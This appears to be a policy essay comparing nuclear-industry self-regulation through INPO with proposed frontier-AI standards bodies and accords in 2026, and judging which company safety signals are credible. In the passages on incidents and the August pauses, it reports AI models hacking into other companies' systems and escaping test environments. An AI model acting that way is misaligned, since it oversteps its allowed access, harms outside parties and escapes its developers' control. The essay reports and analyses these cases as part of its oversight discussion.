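A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. By the end of that year the companies that ran American reactors had founded INPO, and all of them joined. It has several ways of influencing them:

- *Peer inspection*: about every two years, a team spends roughly two weeks at each plant watching people work. Some of the inspectors come from other operators.
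- *Loaned staff*: operators lend INPO employees, usually for 18 months to two years. They see how other plants do things and take the better ideas home.
- *Ratings*: each plant gets a grade from 1, the best, to 5. The public doesn't see the grades, but the chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's.
- *Insurance*: the operators jointly own an insurer that requires INPO membership and takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.
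- *The regulator*: INPO can't close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can.

The political scientist Joseph Rees described how these work together in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the industry. His main example is Peach Bottom, also in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. In 1987 the regulator shut it down after learning that staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's plans to fix the problems weren't good enough, and the company's top executives left. Pressure from other operators worked much better once the regulator had acted.

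In 1980 a typical American reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times a year. By the late 1990s the average was below one, and reactors spent much more of their time producing power. These improvements weren't all due to INPO, because the regulator had also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators were gaining experience. No comparable group of reactors stayed outside INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for chemicals. INPO also misses problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's lid, which neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed.

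### Which of these conditions AI has

| | Responsible Care before 2002 | INPO | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who belongs** | Association members only | Every operator | Some developers |
| **Who inspects** | Nobody from outside | INPO and rival operators | A few evaluators, on terms each company negotiates |
| **Price of a bad result** | None in practice | Embarrassment among peers, dearer insurance, trouble with the regulator | Bad publicity |
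| **Regulator that can stop a member** | Yes, but not for breaking the codes | Yes | No US regulator with a general power to do so |
| **Competition between members** | Strong | Weak until the late 1990s | Strong |

Somewhat like nuclear operators, frontier AI developers can be hurt by one another's failures. After the attack on Hugging Face, all of OpenAI's rivals had to answer questions about their own agents. But an AI company can also gain customers when a competitor is discredited. Most nuclear operators had a regional monopoly when they founded INPO, so they lost nothing by teaching each other how to run a plant.

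The missing regulator is easier to fix than the competition. Amodei relies heavily on voluntary steps but still thinks that only a law can make every company comply, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists what British law lacks, including powers to get access to models, independent verification of companies' safety claims, mandatory incident reports and a power to stop. If AI developers set up a body modelled on INPO now, its members would have no regulator to report a careless peer to.

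### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, who proposed in July 2026 that the United States create an organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. A working group has reportedly been meeting since then. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes Hassabis as saying that industry would probably have to provide most of the money, because testing on this scale needs expensive computing and people whom developers also want to hire.

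His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private body funded by its members, but the law requires brokers who deal with the public to join. It can fine them or ban them from the business, and a federal agency supervises it. The three AI companies originally wanted federal oversight too, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order didn't get enough support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Without federal oversight, SAFA would have FINRA's structure but neither compulsory membership nor a supervisor, which makes it look more like the early Responsible Care.

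SAFA would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. Nobody has said what it could do to a company that fell short. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) adds that it would turn the three companies' public promises into practical benchmarks and help developers test models before release. These benchmarks could make it possible to check the vaguer promises in the Seoul frameworks.

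It is still unclear who would run the tests. The companies were considering whether SAFA should assess models itself. If SAFA only certifies auditors, developers could choose a lenient one. If it tests the models, it needs access to competing companies' unreleased models, and its staff would know more about the industry's plans than anyone else. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models, but people in the industry told reporters that it had too little money and expertise to examine the most complex systems.

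The companies had approached two people about running SAFA: Sriram Krishnan, who advised President Trump's White House on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. The Information reported in September that SAFA might launch as early as the end of the year, but by early December the founders don't seem to have announced a launch, a chief executive or any further members.

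Several important developers are outside the group. Meta looks unlikely to join because Mark Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products. No company best known for publishing its models' weights, such as Mistral or DeepSeek, is among the founders. A standard that assumes a developer can switch off a faulty model wouldn't suit these companies, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

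### The White House Accord

Meta signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. They agreed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 to police themselves through internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The accord fits Zuckerberg's position quite well, since each company controls its own models and none has to accept a rival's judgement.

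On 3 December the companies met members of the administration's AI task force to discuss how to put the accord into practice. CNA (2026) gives the dates from the White House's statement:

- By *31 December 2026*, each company forms an internal team and hires an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It also announces how it will introduce controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
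- By *31 January 2027*, each company has minimum standards for those controls in place. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review how well it is complying.

The Seoul summit showed that deadlines are an improvement on principles, and outsiders will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor. But a company can meet all these deadlines without running any extra tests. The published terms let each company choose its own auditor, don't specify what the auditor may see or publish, and include no penalty. The results could easily be as thin as most of the Seoul frameworks.

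### Do such bodies shut out competitors?

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the largest American labs in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but, according to The Straits Times, saw the dispute as being over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". A standard can harm a small company without mentioning it. If certification takes four months and costs $5 million, a company that earns billions will hardly notice, but a company with one model and a year of cash may have to sell itself.

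Gomez has an interest too. Cohere's safety framework scored lowest of the twelve in SaferAI's study, so a strict standard would probably burden his company more than Anthropic. He may still be right, and the head of the Federal Trade Commission made much the same complaint about companies shielding themselves from competition.

Other critics think such a body would be too weak. Stan mentions Bill Gates, who said that self-regulation isn't enough for AI. This partly conflicts with the complaint about exclusion, because a weak body can't do much to exclude anyone. But both complaints would be right if SAFA were strict with newcomers and lenient with its founders.

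The founders' reply starts with the airline precedent that OpenAI's Chris Lehane cited. According to Claims Journal, he also said that the three companies didn't need an antitrust waiver to work together on safety. In a statement on 30 November, OpenAI argued that without shared rules, cautious developers would be left behind. The founders can also point out that they asked for government oversight first, which a cartel would not usually want, though established companies have sometimes welcomed rules that burden newcomers more.

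These are good reasons for companies to cooperate on safety, but they don't settle Gomez's question about who writes the rules. SAFA could address it by giving smaller developers votes on its standards and charging fees in proportion to revenue. People could also watch whether any of its three founders ever fails certification. If SAFA certified all three every year and rejected only outsiders, Gomez's name for it would be fair.

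### Signs to look for

Programme organisers tend to count what is easy to count, such as meetings and signatures, and Responsible Care would have done well on that measure. Conduct that a careless company would find burdensome is better evidence of whether developers have reason to trust each other, for the reasons given in the earlier Bayes' rule example.

| Sign | What it costs the company | What to ask |
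|---|---|---|
| **Activity** | | |
| Meetings held | Staff time | Did anyone do anything differently afterwards? |
| Papers signed | Almost nothing | Is there a task, a date and someone to check it? |
| **Conduct** | | |
| Incidents disclosed early | Bad press, lawsuits, nervous customers | How long after discovery, and was a journalist already asking? |
| Releases or training delayed | Sales, and some of its lead | Who decides when the delay ends, and on what evidence? |
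| Access granted | Secrets, and control over the story | Can the evaluator publish a finding the company dislikes? |
| Standards kept after a rival's lapse | A chance to get ahead | Did the company check itself, or take advantage? |

How a company behaves after a rival fails to keep a promise is probably the hardest evidence to fake, because the company can't choose when that will happen. It is also the evidence closest to what trust means here, since cooperation matters most when cutting corners is tempting.

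Any of these signs can mislead if people check it only once. A single delay may have many causes, but if a developer delayed three times in two years, and an evaluator confirmed its published reasons each time, the delays would be hard to explain as anything but caution.

### Incidents and access in autumn 2026

Companies signed the White House Accord, sent people to the Dumfries House meetings and endorsed each other's essays, but these actions provide very little evidence of whether they kept their promises.

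The record on disclosing incidents is mixed. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the year's main cases. Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins within days of finding them. Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse model had hacked another company during a test. Google took about four months to disclose that Gemini had got into three companies in May, and reported it on 18 September only after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked.

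So Google, which is helping to found SAFA, did worse on this measure than Meta, which refuses to coordinate. Zuckerberg's refusal is stronger evidence of how he wants the industry organised than of how carefully Meta tests its models, and the research on Responsible Care gives reason not to assume that members behave better than non-members. His refusal still makes restraint harder for everyone else. If Meta won't say what it would do when others hold back, its rivals can't make their own restraint depend on Meta's, and they have to assume it might never stop.

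Anthropic has gone furthest in granting access, with its embedded evaluators, while OpenAI has accepted narrower terms. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also published the company's internal perplexity scores, which measure how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Pachocki admitted that the scores show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. Staff of METR, who see a lot of company data, praised the decision to publish them.

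Pachocki wants developers to use perplexity as a common measure for setting limits on their models. This would be easier to check than a vague promise, but perplexity covers only the first stage of training. OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, although the later model could do far more. Scores from different companies are comparable only if the companies use the same test text and adjust for how each model splits text into pieces. An outside evaluator would have to hold the text and run the test, because a model trained on the text would look more capable than it was, and a company that chose its own text could make its model look less capable.

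### The announcements of 30 November

The training delay that Amodei announced on 30 November was to last at least six weeks. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* gives the fullest list of the measures that accompanied it. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior leaders. It had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

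Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes the company's announced delay as a pause in general releases, but also says that Anthropic has kept updating its best models in recent months. The delay applies to training the next model.

A six-week delay in training may set Anthropic back considerably. Amodei has long claimed that Anthropic sometimes gives up part of its lead for safety, and he points out that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, six weeks now brings about as much progress as twelve weeks did then. Anthropic loses less than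 that, because it is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help build the next. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days when a model is significantly more powerful. The company is therefore trying out a wait about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it recommends for all developers.

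OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours later, but announced no new delay or staff transfer. In the statement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to commit to the same. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

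Under the table above, this statement counts as a signed paper. OpenAI had made its sacrifices earlier. In August it paused some training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave as reasons the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI paused again in September after another escape, "at a real competitive cost" in its own words. It had to make that decision without knowing what standards its rivals were applying, information that regular contact is supposed to supply.

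These pauses gave OpenAI's competitors a chance to get ahead. Anthropic kept releasing models through the autumn, which broke no promise but wouldn't have reassured OpenAI. Anthropic's own delay in November then gave OpenAI and Google the same chance. Neither company seems to have announced a matching delay by early December.

### Other explanations

Amodei said no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay. Even so, Anthropic had several reasons to want good news about safety that week.

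Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. On the day Amodei announced the delay, they rose 15.9 percent, adding well over $100 billion to the value of a company worth around $1.3 trillion. Nobody can be sure that the delay caused the rise. But if investors reward a company for being careful, a careless company has a reason to announce a delay too, and the next such announcement will be weaker evidence than this one. Rewarding caution may still be good for safety, because a company that profits from being careful doesn't need to trust its rivals as much in order to do so.

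More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day it went public, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. Several well-known safety researchers had broken with the company. Anthropic had not confirmed a rumour that it had found a way to use AI against encryption, and some experts thought the rumour was overblown.

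Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most capable models could be safely released. For a rival, staff pressure is a more encouraging explanation of a company's restraint than public protest, because the employees are likely to still be there next year, while the protesters may have stopped.

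California had sued OpenAI two weeks earlier, which gave OpenAI a reason to publish something reassuring. Because of the class action, Anthropic had to present the delay as its own decision, whatever its rivals had said or done.

Large projects often run late, and a company that wasn't ready to start training in November could have described an ordinary delay as caution. Moving more than 100 people away from building models is harder to explain this way, since it would delay the project further.

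These motives are compatible. A rival needs to know whether Anthropic would do the same when its shares weren't rising, not which motive mattered most. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, but he didn't publish a test that outsiders could use to judge that progress. METR's team inside the company could report what standard Anthropic applied, whether the company met it, and whether the staff it moved were still working on safety in the summer.
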